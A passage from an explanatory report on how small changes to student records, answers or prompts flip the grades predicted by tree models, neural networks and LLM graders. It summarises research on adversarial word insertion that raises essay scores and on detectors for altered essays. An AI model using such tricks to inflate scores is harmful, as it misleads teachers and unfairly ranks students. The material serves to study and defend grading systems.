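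The steps can also go in opposite directions. Suppose one boosted tree subtracts 0.6 marks for 8 or more absences, and another adds 0.6 for 9 or more because the few past pupils with 9 absences happened to do well. A pupil whose predicted total is 10.4 with 7 absences would get 9.8 with 8 and 10.4 again with 9, so the model would predict that she passes with 7 or 9 absences but fails with 8.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a reversal within a small range of inputs a glitch. Its hypothetical example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch is harder to defend than an ordinary jump. A school might have a reason to treat 8 absences very differently from 7, but it is unlikely to have one for treating 8 as worse than both 7 and 9.

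Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every boosted-tree model they examined, including a breast cancer model in which three cancer specialists confirmed the anomaly. But their main search covered all possible inputs, many of which may never occur in practice. When they searched only near randomly chosen test cases, they found no glitches in three of ten models. In another model, they found 34 glitches around 2,200 test cases, compared with 258 cases in which a small change altered the predicted class. They suspect most glitches occur where training data is sparse, but they haven't tested this.

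### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neither step produces a jump, so an ordinary ReLU network's score doesn't jump either. If only absences vary, the score plotted against absences is a connected line of straight segments with different slopes.

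One of those segments can be very steep. In the table, the network's predicted grade falls by 0.1 marks between 6 and 7 absences but by 1.5 between 7 and 8. If the school counted half-days and the line between 7 and 8 were straight, the network would predict 9.85 for a pupil with 7.5 absences, halfway between the two predictions. But if the school records only whole absences, the steep slope has the same effect on pupils as a jump.

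Steepness can come from the training data. Suppose two past pupils have the same earlier marks, but one had 7 absences and a final mark of 13, while the other had 8 absences and a final mark of 9. If a network reproduces both final marks exactly, its prediction must fall by 4 marks over that one absence. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* shows this effect in networks with one input. The line between two neighbouring training points had a slope of about 4, and networks large enough to fit every point had a maximum slope very close to 4.

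The steepest network in that experiment was a smaller one with half the capacity needed to fit every point, so a larger network is not necessarily more erratic. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also supports the common belief that very large networks fit their data more smoothly.

A network's prediction can also change sharply when inputs vary in a way they never did in the training data. Suppose a school's records list absences twice, once from the class register and once from the school report, and the two numbers agree for every past pupil. The network starts with random weights on the two columns. Because the columns are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the random difference between them remains. If a clerk then changes one column to 8 and leaves the other at 7, the effect on the score depends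 partly on that difference, which is unrelated to pupils' marks.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed this mechanism mathematically. They considered networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and data that vary in only some of the possible directions. With high probability when there are many untested directions, the slope in those directions is at least

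√(½ × share of hidden units active × share of directions untested).

If half the units are active and half the directions are untested, this is about 0.35 per unit of input. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, a small change in an untested direction is enough to switch the predicted class, and that the same change can do this for many inputs.

These conditions rule out most school records. Even a network with two hidden units would need more than 150 untested directions, but Rita's record has about thirty entries. The result is more relevant to graders that turn an essay into a long list of numbers, although a student can alter those numbers only by changing her words. Melamed and colleagues also found that starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the network less sensitive to changes in the untested directions.

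### LLM graders

An LLM reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), so its input can only change by whole tokens. BERT-based graders also read tokens, but their last layer computes a number that can change by any amount. A prompted LLM usually writes the mark as text, so a jump can also occur in the output.

To write a token, the LLM first computes a probability for each candidate. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable one. Suppose the LLM gives the mark "10" a probability of 52% and "9" 48%. If Rita changes one word and the probabilities become 49% and 51%, the printed mark drops from 10 to 9. The probability-weighted average of the two marks falls only from 9.52 to 9.49.

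The drop can also be larger than one mark. If "12" has a probability of 40%, "8" has 39% and other marks share the rest, moving one percentage point from "12" to "8" lowers the printed mark by four. A reader who sees only the 12, two marks above the cut-off, can't tell that the LLM was almost as likely to print a fail.

Marks with decimals may take several tokens. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o model writes as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". The marks 9.9 and 10.1 are close as numbers but begin with different tokens. Once the model has picked "9" followed by a decimal point, the remaining tokens can only set the decimals, so the mark will stay below 10.

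If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, with "10" at 52% and "9" at 48%, two runs on the same answer would disagree about half the time. Greedy decoding removes this deliberate randomness but doesn't make the mark less sensitive to changes in the input.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this sensitivity on a task that resembles predicting grades from records. They generated artificial data with ten inputs from a linear formula plus random noise, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, to predict the result from examples in its prompt. In one setting with ten examples, renaming the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on changed the mean absolute error by 82%. In another setting, reversing the order of the examples changed it by 34%. Neither change would affect a linear regression, which ignores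 column names and row order.

Training the LLM on 4,000 examples reduced the effect of new names to about 2%, but changing the data format still altered the error by up to 24%. These percentages, like the earlier averages, don't measure how far any one prediction moved. The researchers repeated the experiment and concluded that randomness in the LLM's output did not explain the differences. In a second model, whose internal workings they could inspect, the first and last examples in the prompt had more influence than those in the middle, which may partly explain why order mattered.

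## Experiments on models that predict grades from student records

Researchers have published very little on how small changes in a record alter the student's predicted grade. The closest experiments replaced whole values, left out part of a record or redefined its columns, and measured the effect on all students together. Their published results don't include how many predicted grades change when one absence is added to each student's record. There is more evidence on small changes in the training data, but the most detailed of those experiments used medical and bank records.

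### Swapping values in the Student Performance data

Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, looked for features (columns of the record) in the Portuguese school data that might bias a model. They first removed highly correlated features, trained a model on nine-tenths of the records and predicted the final marks in the remaining tenth. Then, for each feature in turn, they changed only that feature in 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the test records and ran the model again.

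The swap reversed yes/no answers. For a number, the researchers split the range in the middle and drew a random value from the other half. Absences range from 0 to 93, so Rita's 7 would become a number from 47 upwards. The researchers ruled out the most extreme replacements with a 20% limit on how far a swap could distort a numerical entry.

Openja and colleagues compared the predictions before and after each swap with four measures of distance between distributions. The simplest is the total variation distance:

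distance = ½ × the sum, over all grades, of |share before − share after|

Suppose a model predicts 20 passes and 10 fails in a class of 30, then 14 passes and 16 fails after a swap. The share of passes falls by 20 percentage points and the share of fails rises by the same amount, so the distance is 0.20.

Three features changed the predictions most: whether the pupil wants to go on to higher education, the mother's education, and the pupil's absences. Nursery school attendance, whether the parents live together, the father's job and the pupil's sex changed them least. The ranking was similar under all four measures, and the distances grew as the researchers swapped more records.

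The reported features don't include the first- and second-period marks, which are the best predictors of the final mark. The three leading features would probably matter much less in a model that uses those marks.

The researchers also changed features in pairs, because one feature may influence another that affects the prediction. A pupil's sex had little effect alone but a larger one in this test, partly because its total includes more pairs. Each feature's total is the sum of the results for its pairs with all the features that come after it in an assumed causal order. Sex came first of 23 features, so its total covers 22 pairs, while absences came last and had none.

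### What a swap reveals about small changes

The total variation distance between two sets of predicted grades is only a lower limit for the flip rate, because opposite changes cancel out. If 5 pupils in the class of 30 go from a predicted pass to a predicted fail and 5 others go from a fail to a pass, the numbers of passes and fails stay the same, so the distance is 0 even though the flip rate is 33%. With a distance of 0.20, at least 6 of the 30 predictions must have changed, and possibly many more.

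The experiment also never tested an eighth absence, because 7 and 8 are in the same half of the range. Scaling down the effect of a large swap doesn't give the effect of one absence. In the invented models of the previous section, going from 7 to 60 absences lowers Rita's mark by 2.65 in the linear model and by 1.9 in the decision tree. The linear model is more sensitive to this swap, but the tree is more sensitive to an eighth absence, which lowers her mark by the full 1.9 in the tree and by only 0.05 in the linear model.

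The results for yes/no entries are more useful, because switching the answer is the smallest change such an entry allows. Whether a pupil planned to enter higher education was among the most influential features, so one wrong tick on the questionnaire could affect the prediction of a model that doesn't use earlier marks. The experiment doesn't show how many pupils' predicted grades such an error would change.

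### Removing and redefining inputs

Student records are often incomplete. *Detecting Struggling Student Programmers using Proficiency Taxonomies* (2025) describes a model that uses students' past programming tasks to predict their success on future ones. The researchers started with 30 past tasks and gradually removed the earliest. They measured the model's quality by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen student who succeeds above one who doesn't. The ROC-AUC stayed about the same down to 22 tasks and then fell steeply. On average, a few missing tasks would therefore do little harm to a forecast if the record is long, but more if it is short.

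A school also has to decide how to define its data, such as whether idle hours count as study time when a student leaves a chat window open overnight. In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) tested such choices on 175 student records from a university course on AI in which the students used an LLM as a tutor. The researchers summarised each student's chats over a semester in 14 features, such as the number of prompts and of active days, and used them to predict the student's assignment score out of 100.

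In the main version, a conversation's length included idle time. In another version, the researchers limited the effect of long pauses and removed program code before counting sentences. They also tried adding a feature and removing groups of features. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) of boosted trees, which had the lowest error of the six model types they tested.

| Version | MAE in points |
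|---|---|
| Main version with 14 features | 3.023 |
| One feature added | 3.024 |
| Time and sentence features redefined | 3.021 |
| Three features on types of request removed | 3.070 |
| Prompt count, conversation count and active days removed | 3.079 |
| No features: the median score predicted for everyone | 3.138 |

The added feature made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it can be calculated from the numbers of prompts and conversations. The new definitions also barely changed the error, although they affected how the researchers measured time for every student.

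### Why stability alone is no sign of quality

This stability is not reassuring because, as the last row of the table shows, the features added so little to the forecast that changing their definitions could hardly make it worse. A forecast that gives every student the median score is perfectly stable, since no change in a student's record can alter it. The boosted trees improved on it by only 0.114 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 0.245 to a deterioration of 0.013, so the true improvement could be zero. None of the six models clearly beat the median, and three had larger errors.

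The median was hard to beat partly because 91% of the students scored above 90. For the lowest-scoring quarter, the boosted trees were off by 7.30 points on average, compared with 8.07 for predicting the median and 6.67 for predicting the mean. This quarter accounted for 62% of the boosted trees' total error. A system meant to find struggling students could therefore have a small, stable average error and still be least accurate for the students it is supposed to help.

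Individual predictions can also change a lot while the average error stays the same. Suppose Rita and her classmate Inês both end the year with a 10. One version of a model predicts 9 for Rita and 11 for Inês, while another predicts 11 for Rita and 9 for Inês. Both versions have an MAE of 1, but each student's predicted grade differs by 2 points between them. The stable average error in Dong and colleagues' figures therefore doesn't show that each student's prediction was stable.

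Some relationships in their data depended on a few students. The correlation between a student's score and the share of their prompts labeled as contextual questions was −0.33, but it weakened to −0.17 when the researchers left out the six students who scored below 80. A model trained without those six might therefore give this feature much less weight, which would affect its predictions for everyone else.

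### Two dropout trees from one survey

The National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013) gives an older example of how much a model can depend on the students in its training data. It randomly splits 16,000 students from a US survey that began in 1988 into two groups of 8,000, and fits a decision tree to each group to predict the risk of dropping out of school. The two trees have identical accuracy but very different structures. One tree first separates students with many discipline problems from the rest, while the other first separates students with low grades.

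*Example of Decision-Tree Models Fit to Two Samples from NELS88 Dataset* (Ridgeway, 2013) lists all the splits and predicted risks, so anyone can run the same student through both trees. The four students below are invented.

| Student | Tree that starts with discipline | Tree that starts with grades |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades, few discipline problems, family not of low socioeconomic status | 5.5% | 6% |
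| Low grades, rarely disciplined, family not of low socioeconomic status | 5.5% | 18% |
| Good grades, many discipline problems, parents with high academic aspirations for the student | 16% | 6% |
| Good grades, many discipline problems, parents with low academic aspirations for the student, frequent changes of school | 65% | 6% |

The trees give the first student almost the same risk, but their predictions for the last student differ by 59 percentage points. If a school offered help to students with a risk above 50%, the last student would get it under one tree but not the other. Two equally accurate trees can differ this way because they can make the same number of mistakes about different students.

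The National Institute of Justice advises focusing on a model's accuracy and not reading too much into the structure of a tree, just as people trust a watch without understanding how it works. The comparison works for someone who only needs good forecasts on average, such as an official planning next year's budget. It is less helpful to an individual student because two equally accurate trees, unlike two accurate watches, can produce very different estimates of her risk.

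The two halves had no students in common, so the training data changed completely, much as it would if a school retrained its model on a new group of students.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that perform about equally well give conflicting predictions for the same person. One of its examples is a student who loses educational opportunities because a developer happened to choose one of these models rather than another.

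Kuzilek (2024), in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, compared equally good models on data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. He trained decision trees, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees to predict results from students' backgrounds. The models ranked the background features differently, though the rankings were more consistent when the models predicted two outcomes than when they predicted several. Deprivation in a student's area and the student's previous education were important overall, but their importance varied from course to course.

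Retraining the same type of model on the same data from a different random starting point can change its explanations. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), adversarial training reduced this variation in some of the courses studied.

Rankings like these matter to teachers who use them to give study advice. *Explainable Learning Analytics* (Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model's stability as how consistently it ranks features from one run of a course to the next. A model that is stable in this sense can still change a student's predicted grade. For example, absences could remain the most important feature for years while the split point moved from 7.5 to 6.5, which would change the forecast for a student with 7 absences.

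### Measuring how easily a tree changes

To find out how far a small change in the training data alters a tree, Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, considered what happens when one record is missing. A developer trains a tree on all the records, removes one, trains a second tree and measures the distance between the two. Repeating this for every record and averaging the distances gives the average sensitivity:

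average sensitivity = (1 / n) × the sum, over all n records, of the distance between the full tree and the tree trained without that record

To measure the structural distance between two trees, the developer starts from the first split, finds the part the trees share, and counts the remaining splits and leaves in both. If the first splits differ, every split and leaf counts.

Hara and Yoshida estimated this sensitivity by removing random sets of records, from a single record up to 30% of the data. One test used 436 breast cancer records, about as many as the 395 mathematics records in the Portuguese data. They removed a random 10% of the records and retrained the tree, repeating this 100 times. The ordinary greedy method, which always picks the best split available, produced the original tree in only 10 of the 100 runs.

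An ordinary tree can change so easily because two splits are often almost equally good. Suppose one split classifies 90 past pupils correctly and another 89. If the school removes a few records, the counts might fall to 85 and 86, and the greedy method would switch to the second split. Everything below that split could then change too.

Hara and Yoshida's alternative draws the split at random, with higher probabilities for better splits. Two almost equally good splits have almost the same chance of being drawn, both before and after the removal. If the developer reuses the same random numbers, the method will usually pick the same split again. In the breast cancer test, it produced its original tree in 72 of 100 runs. The loss of accuracy on new cases was limited in most of their datasets. However, the choice between two nearly equal splits is still arbitrary, so with other random numbers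 the school might get a different tree and some pupils might get a different forecast.

The distance between two trees is also a poor guide to the number of flips. Suppose a school passes pupils who have a second mark of at least 10 and no more than 7 absences. One tree splits on the mark and then on absences, and another splits in the opposite order. They give every pupil the same result, but their distance is 10, because each has two splits and three leaves and the first splits differ. If a single leaf changes from "pass" to "fail", the distance is only 2, even if half the class is in that leaf. Hara and Yoshida prefer a structural measure because people read trees to understand the data, but they suggest counting changed predictions in future work, which would be more informative for a school.

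### Noise within a leaf and changes in the tree

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) examines how much a prediction varies because past outcomes were partly due to chance. A pupil with a 60% chance of passing appears in the school's records as either a pass or a fail, though the other result was also possible. A decision tree trained on the other possible results might give a new pupil a different prediction. Cavus divides this variation into two parts, called leaf regret and structural regret.

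Leaf regret is the variation that would remain if the tree's splits stayed the same. The tree's prediction is the share of past pupils in a leaf who passed, and this share varies by chance. Its variance is

leaf regret = p × (1 − p) / n

where p is the probability of passing in that leaf and n is the number of past pupils in it. With p = 0.6 and 25 pupils, the variance is 0.0096, which corresponds to a typical variation of about 10 percentage points. With 100 pupils, the typical variation is about 5 points.

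Structural regret is the variation that arises when a tree's splits change and put a new pupil in a different group. Cavus estimated both this and the variation within leaves on three bank and credit datasets. For each dataset, he simulated 200 alternative sets of outcomes and trained a tree on each. The variance from changes in structure was about 7, 13 and 15 times the variance within leaves across the three datasets.

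These ratios compare variances, so they look larger than the effect on a person's prediction. In the dataset with a ratio of 7, predictions typically varied by about 4 percentage points from noise within leaves and about 10 points from changes in structure. Cavus's general procedure for estimating structural regret also retrains the whole tree, so it probably counts some noise within leaves as structural. Even if all of that noise were subtracted, the structural variance would still be about 6 to 14 times the variance from noise within leaves.

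Cavus didn't test student records. If school data behave in the same way, requiring more pupils per leaf will remove only the smaller part of the variation, and developers would do better to make the splits more stable. But the splits might vary less in school data, because one strong predictor, such as the second-period mark, could produce the same first split almost every time.

Cavus also tested whether a decision-maker could use these measures to set aside unreliable predictions. He removed the people with the most variable predictions and calculated the model's recall (the share of positive cases it identified) among those who remained. In one credit dataset, recall rose from 92% to 100%. In several others it fell towards zero, so the model missed almost all the positive cases in the remaining group. A school that relied only on its most stable predictions could overlook most of the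 pupils who are about to fail.

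## Experiments that alter the student's answer

Researchers have tested automated graders on altered answers far more directly than they have tested predictors on altered records. They edit an answer, have the system mark it again and compare the two scores. A difference is a fault only if a fair marker would have ignored the edit. It should also be larger than the difference that can occur when the system marks the same answer twice. Even then, it may be too small to change the grade.

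### A few added words

In 2021, Singla and colleagues ran such tests on three essay scorers. Two were the BERT-based system and the design with stored answers (a memory network) described earlier. The third was SkipFlow, a neural network built to measure how well the parts of an essay fit together. They tested each scorer on eight questions, with about 100 essays per question. These scorers don't draw words at random as an LLM does, so any change in score should come from the edit.

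To test for oversensitivity, the researchers added the same few words to every essay on a question. A search program chose the words by trying replacements one at a time and keeping those that changed the scores most. In their summary, Singla and colleagues said that scores changed for about 95% of essays, but the detailed results for three added words vary much more. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of essays whose score rose with words chosen to raise it, and the second is the share whose score fell with words chosen to lower it.

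| Question and scale | SkipFlow | BERT-based | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, 2 to 12 | 68% / 43% | 71% / 53% | 67% / 38% |
| Question 4, 0 to 3 | 100% / 14% | 89% / 31% | 89% / 15% |
| Question 6, 0 to 4 | 86% / 40% | 66% / 27% | 86% / 40% |
| Question 7, 0 to 30 | 56% / 81% | 55% / 77% | 60% / 80% |
| Question 8, 0 to 60 | 43% / 75% | 46% / 61% | 41% / 70% |

These percentages leave out how far each score moved, so they are not flip rates. Some of the changes were large. On question 5, which is scored from 0 to 4, three words raised SkipFlow's score for every essay, by an average of 2 points, which must have changed many grades.

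The search was for the worst case, so the results don't show how often three ordinary words would change a score. But the words it found worked on more than one essay, and about 80% of them also worked on a different question.

Two experienced raters compared 50 of these altered essays with the originals and recommended slightly lower scores for the altered versions, so a rise of 2 points was wrong in both direction and size.

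### Large edits that changed little

The same scorers were also overstable, meaning that their scores changed too little when the essays changed. When Singla and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each essay, SkipFlow's scores changed by 10%, the BERT-based system's by 3% and the memory network's by 2%. About half of the changes were increases. Replacing up to a fifth of the words with similar ones changed the scores by an average of 9.8%, 3% and 2.4%, respectively. In one example, the researchers added the statement that the world is flat to the start of an essay. Two scorers gave the essay one more point out of 30, and the third gave it the same score.

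The two raters confirmed that these edits damaged the essays, as intended. They agreed that the score should fall for 78% of the essays with replaced words and for all the other edited essays they checked.

The evidence from deleting words is less clear. After the researchers removed the quarter of the words that contributed least to the score, the BERT-based system's agreement with human markers was still at least 95% of its original value. On question 7, however, removing only a fifth of the words lowered that system's score for 88% of essays, by an average of 1.5 points out of 30. Agreement across a set of essays can stay high while most scores fall a little, because the ranking of the essays hardly changes.

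SkipFlow's scores fell for 96% of essays in this test, by an average of 11% of the scale. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, had reported a fall for only 18% of essays, by about 1% of the scale. Only the memory network was stable in both papers, with a fall of about 1% for a third of essays. Parekh and colleagues also found that about 31% of an essay's words were enough to reproduce SkipFlow's score to within one point, compared with about 51% for the memory network.

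### How one mechanism can cause both faults

To find out why the scorers behaved this way, Singla and colleagues divided each score among the words of the essay. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty input and moves in small steps towards the full essay, recording how strongly the score responds to each word along the way:

contribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the score with respect to xᵢ between b and x

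Here x is the numerical form of the essay that the model receives, and b is the empty input. An empty essay should score 0, so the contributions add up to the essay's score.

Suppose a scorer gives Rita's essay 6 out of 12 by adding up points for each word, and a word contributes the same amount wherever it appears. The word "evidence" contributes 1.5 points, "because" contributes 1, and all the other words together contribute 3.5. This scorer is overstable because shuffling the words leaves the score at 6, although the essay no longer makes sense. It is also oversensitive because adding one word that contributes 3 points raises the score to 9, even if that word has nothing to do with the topic.

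The words' actual contributions to the score followed this pattern fairly closely and hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the sentences. In one example essay, nothing after the first third added to SkipFlow's score. The memory network responded more to words such as "to" and "of" than to words about the topic. Much of the BERT-based system's score came from the markers that its software adds at the start and end of a text.

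Added words contributed about three times as much to the score as ordinary words. Some of the added words were rare words or misspellings that had occurred mainly in training essays with particular scores, and the scorers had apparently learned to associate them with good or bad essays.

Rita's example is a simplification because adding or removing a word can change the contributions of the remaining words, as Parekh and colleagues point out. SkipFlow's 10% change after shuffling also suggests that word order mattered somewhat.

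### Detecting altered essays

Singla and colleagues proposed detectors that would flag suspicious essays for a human marker. One was a small neural network that checked for unusually large contributions from individual words. It classified 94.3% of test essays correctly on average, and the added words were not in its training data.

Half of the test essays contained added words, however, and the share would be much smaller in a real exam. On question 2, the detector caught 99% of the altered essays, and 84% of the essays it flagged were altered, so it also flagged about 19% of the normal essays. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 exam essays contained added words, the detector would flag nearly all 10 but also about 190 normal ones.

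A second detector used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how unusual a text was compared with normal essays. On three questions, it caught 98% to 100% of shuffled essays and 80% to 83% of essays with replaced words. It wrongly flagged about 1% of normal essays.

In a trial with a language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test takers tried to mislead the company's scorers. Detectors caught 92% of most types of altered answer, but only 52% of those with bad grammar or partial repetition of the question. These are hard to distinguish from honest answers because weak writers make grammar mistakes and many candidates begin by repeating part of the question.

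### Typos, paraphrases and synonyms

A prompted LLM doesn't learn to score from a few hundred marked essays, so it may not have the same faults. In January 2026, Deng and colleagues published tests of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-72B as a grader. They used software to alter pupils' short science answers and measured how often the model's label still matched the human label.

Paraphrases, added hyphens and unusual characters barely changed the match or slightly improved it. Typing errors, scanning errors and extra words that added nothing to the answer measurably reduced the match, and synonyms reduced it most.

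However, this result includes the faulty synonyms mentioned earlier. In one answer, the software replaced a statement that the motor will go on with one that the alarm will go off, and the model rightly marked the new version wrong. In another, it turned a correct explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals into broken English. The model rightly marked this wrong too, but the reason it gave was that the pupil had named quartz, a word that isn't in the answer. Deng and colleagues describe only these two cases in detail, so it is unclear how much of the synonym effect came from answers that the software had spoiled.

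The accuracy figures also don't show the flip rate. As with the average errors in the previous section, opposite changes can cancel out, so many labels may have changed even where accuracy improved slightly after paraphrasing.

This grader rejected more than 90% of the answers that the researchers had replaced with text meant to win undeserved credit.

### Deferring answers when the runs disagree

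The model was also inconsistent on unaltered answers. In the ten-run test described earlier, Deng and colleagues sent an answer to a human marker when too few runs agreed on a label. The table compares their loosest and strictest rules with two labels ("correct" and "incorrect") and with five.

| Labels | Runs that had to agree | Answers the model graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
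| Two | At least 6 of 10 | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | All 10 | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | At least 6 of 10 | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | All 10 | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With five labels, all ten runs agreed on only 54% of the answers, even though the answers were not edited between runs. If a researcher ran each answer once before an edit and once after it, some of the label changes would therefore be noise.

The strict rule removed many doubtful labels, but a teacher would have to mark many answers that the model had already got right. In the two-label version, the rule deferred a further 12.6% of answers. Judging by the figures, the model had labelled about 52% of these correctly, hardly better than chance. With five labels, the rule deferred a further 38.8%, of which the model had labelled about 53% correctly.

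Even when all ten runs agreed, the label was wrong 19% of the time when the model chose between two labels and 36% when it chose among five. Deng and colleagues report separate experiments on deferral and altered answers, so their results don't show whether deferral would catch labels changed by a synonym or typo.

### Writing style in three subjects

Two pupils may know the same thing but write it down differently. In March 2026, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw reported an experiment on this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two LLMs, Qwen 2.5 72B and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, marked all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, spelling and style.

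The models still took off marks for style in the essays. The table shows the average loss in points.

| Rewriting | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Jadhav and colleagues ran each answer only once, but they used settings that remove almost all deliberate randomness. The remaining randomness would probably have raised some scores and lowered others, whereas the losses were very consistent. Since the scores are whole numbers, the reported averages and effect sizes show roughly how the losses were distributed. LLaMA must have deducted exactly 2 points from at least 16 of the 20 informal essays. Qwen deducted one point from 6 of the 20 essays with grammar errors and nothing from the rest.

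Jadhav and colleagues report changes in score rather than grade, so the number of grade changes depends on how scores are converted to grades. If each grade covered two points, such as 7 to 8 and 9 to 10, a two-point loss would always lower the grade by one step, but a one-point loss would do so only for essays with the lower of the two scores in their grade.

It is less certain that the rewriting preserved the meaning. The researchers aimed to keep the content identical but describe no independent check. This is a bigger problem for essays than for equations, because a casual version of an argument may lose a qualification or a link between two steps, while "2x = 8" means the same in either style. Some of the lost points could therefore be deserved, but to explain a loss of 2 points in nearly every essay, the rewriting would have to have done similar damage each time.

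In programming, the losses were close to zero. In mathematics, the only significant loss was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models graded these subjects fairly regardless of style, but a ceiling effect weakens this conclusion for mathematics. The models gave nearly all mathematics answers close to full marks, and their scores had almost no correlation with the human scores, which ranged from 7 to 10. If an answer is well above what a model requires for a 10, the model can judge the informal version to be worse and still give it a 10. A grader that gave everyone full marks would also appear fair in this test. Including partly correct answers would show whether the models can ignore style while still deducting points for mistakes.

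In the two experiments with Qwen 2.5, the effect of rewording also depended heavily on the task. Paraphrasing short science answers barely changed the model's labels, but rewriting essays informally lowered their scores by more than a point. Both Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.3 date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

### Small differences that should change the mark

In reading questions, one or two words can decide whether an answer deserves credit. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) describes a question that asks pupils to name a character trait of a girl called Rose. The answer "caring" names a trait, but "caring for her sister" describes an action. In informal trials, LLMs often accepted actions and passing emotions as traits. Adding more detailed instructions and the full story made little difference.

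Human markers found this question easy to grade. Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached only 0.50.

Hardy's meta-analysis, published in March 2026, combines 890 results from eight studies that used the same ten short-answer questions. The models' grades matched those of human markers less closely on reading questions than on science questions. How well human markers agreed with one another on a question did not predict how well the models would do. A school therefore can't assume that an automated grader will mark a question well because the school's teachers find it easy to mark.

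GPT-type models, which generate text one token at a time, agreed less with human markers than BERT-type models did. The comparison is uneven because, according to the paper's list of studies, all 320 results for BERT-type models came from models trained on scored answers, while about 490 of the 570 results for GPT-type models came from prompting alone. Hardy adjusts for the training method but advises readers to trust the direction of the effects, not their size.

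The selection of studies is another limitation. Of 75 studies that had tested models on these questions, 65 either did not use the standard agreement measure or did not report results for all ten questions. Hardy suspects that researchers tended to leave out poor results.

None of the 890 results compares an answer with an edited version of itself. The low agreement on reading questions could mean that a model overlooks small but important differences in wording, but it could also have other causes. In Hardy's one direct comparison, ChatGPT gave the same story 1 out of 2 when the instructions described the pupil as White and 0 when they described the pupil as Black. Hardy ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference.

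### Whether a scorer responds to the quality that changed

Suppose Rita's essay loses a point after someone adds grammar errors. The scorer may have assessed grammar specifically, or the errors may have lowered its general estimate of the essay's quality. We can't tell which from the score alone. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, October 2026) examined this question in 25 fairly small open LLMs by changing their internal calculations.

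One experiment started with 26 high-scoring responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English. An LLM then made versions that were worse in one respect, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion (how well the sentences connect). For grammar, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". Two trained graders checked all 104 altered responses and identified the intended fault in every one. The graders knew that only one quality was supposed to be worse, so their check shows that they could recognise the fault, not that everything else stayed the same. For example, one response with added spelling mistakes had also lost some capital letters.

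For each quality, Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers when it processed the original responses and when it processed the altered ones. They used this difference as a "direction" for that quality, adding it to the model's internal numbers while the model scored an altered response. If the model assessed grammar separately, the grammar direction should restore the score of a response with bad grammar much better than the vocabulary direction.

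Five of the six directions raised scores, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales of five or six points. The matching direction raised them by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect overall. The direction for relevance of the argument, which is closest to the content of an essay, had no detectable effect.

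Random variation can't explain these results, because the researchers calculated each score from the model's probabilities for all possible marks instead of drawing one at random. However, the changes in score were too small to alter most whole-number marks. Huang and colleagues don't report how many points the altered responses lost before the intervention, so the experiment shows how the models arrive at a score but doesn't show how often bad grammar would change a grade.

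The models were base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and most agreed only modestly with human markers. The result was almost the same in the seven that agreed best. Human markers may also let a general impression influence their judgement of separate qualities. The models may have learned this from people, but the data contained only overall human scores, so they can't be used to test this.

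If larger models trained to follow instructions work similarly, this could help explain why Qwen and LLaMA penalised informal essays despite instructions to ignore style. A model with a single general measure of quality may be unable to separate style from the rest. Nobody has yet run the internal test on those two models. A school that gives separate marks for grammar and vocabulary can run a simpler check by adding only spelling mistakes to some essays and seeing whether the vocabulary mark also falls.

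## Experiments that alter the instructions, the model version or the run

Rita's grade can change with a new prompt, a new model or another run, even if her answer stays the same. A new prompt or model can shift a whole class's marks in the same direction. The flip rate then depends on the size of the shift relative to the width of a grade. Suppose each grade covers 5 marks and students' marks are spread evenly within each grade. If everyone loses 2 marks, about 40% of the students drop a grade.

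### Two exams and a strict preamble

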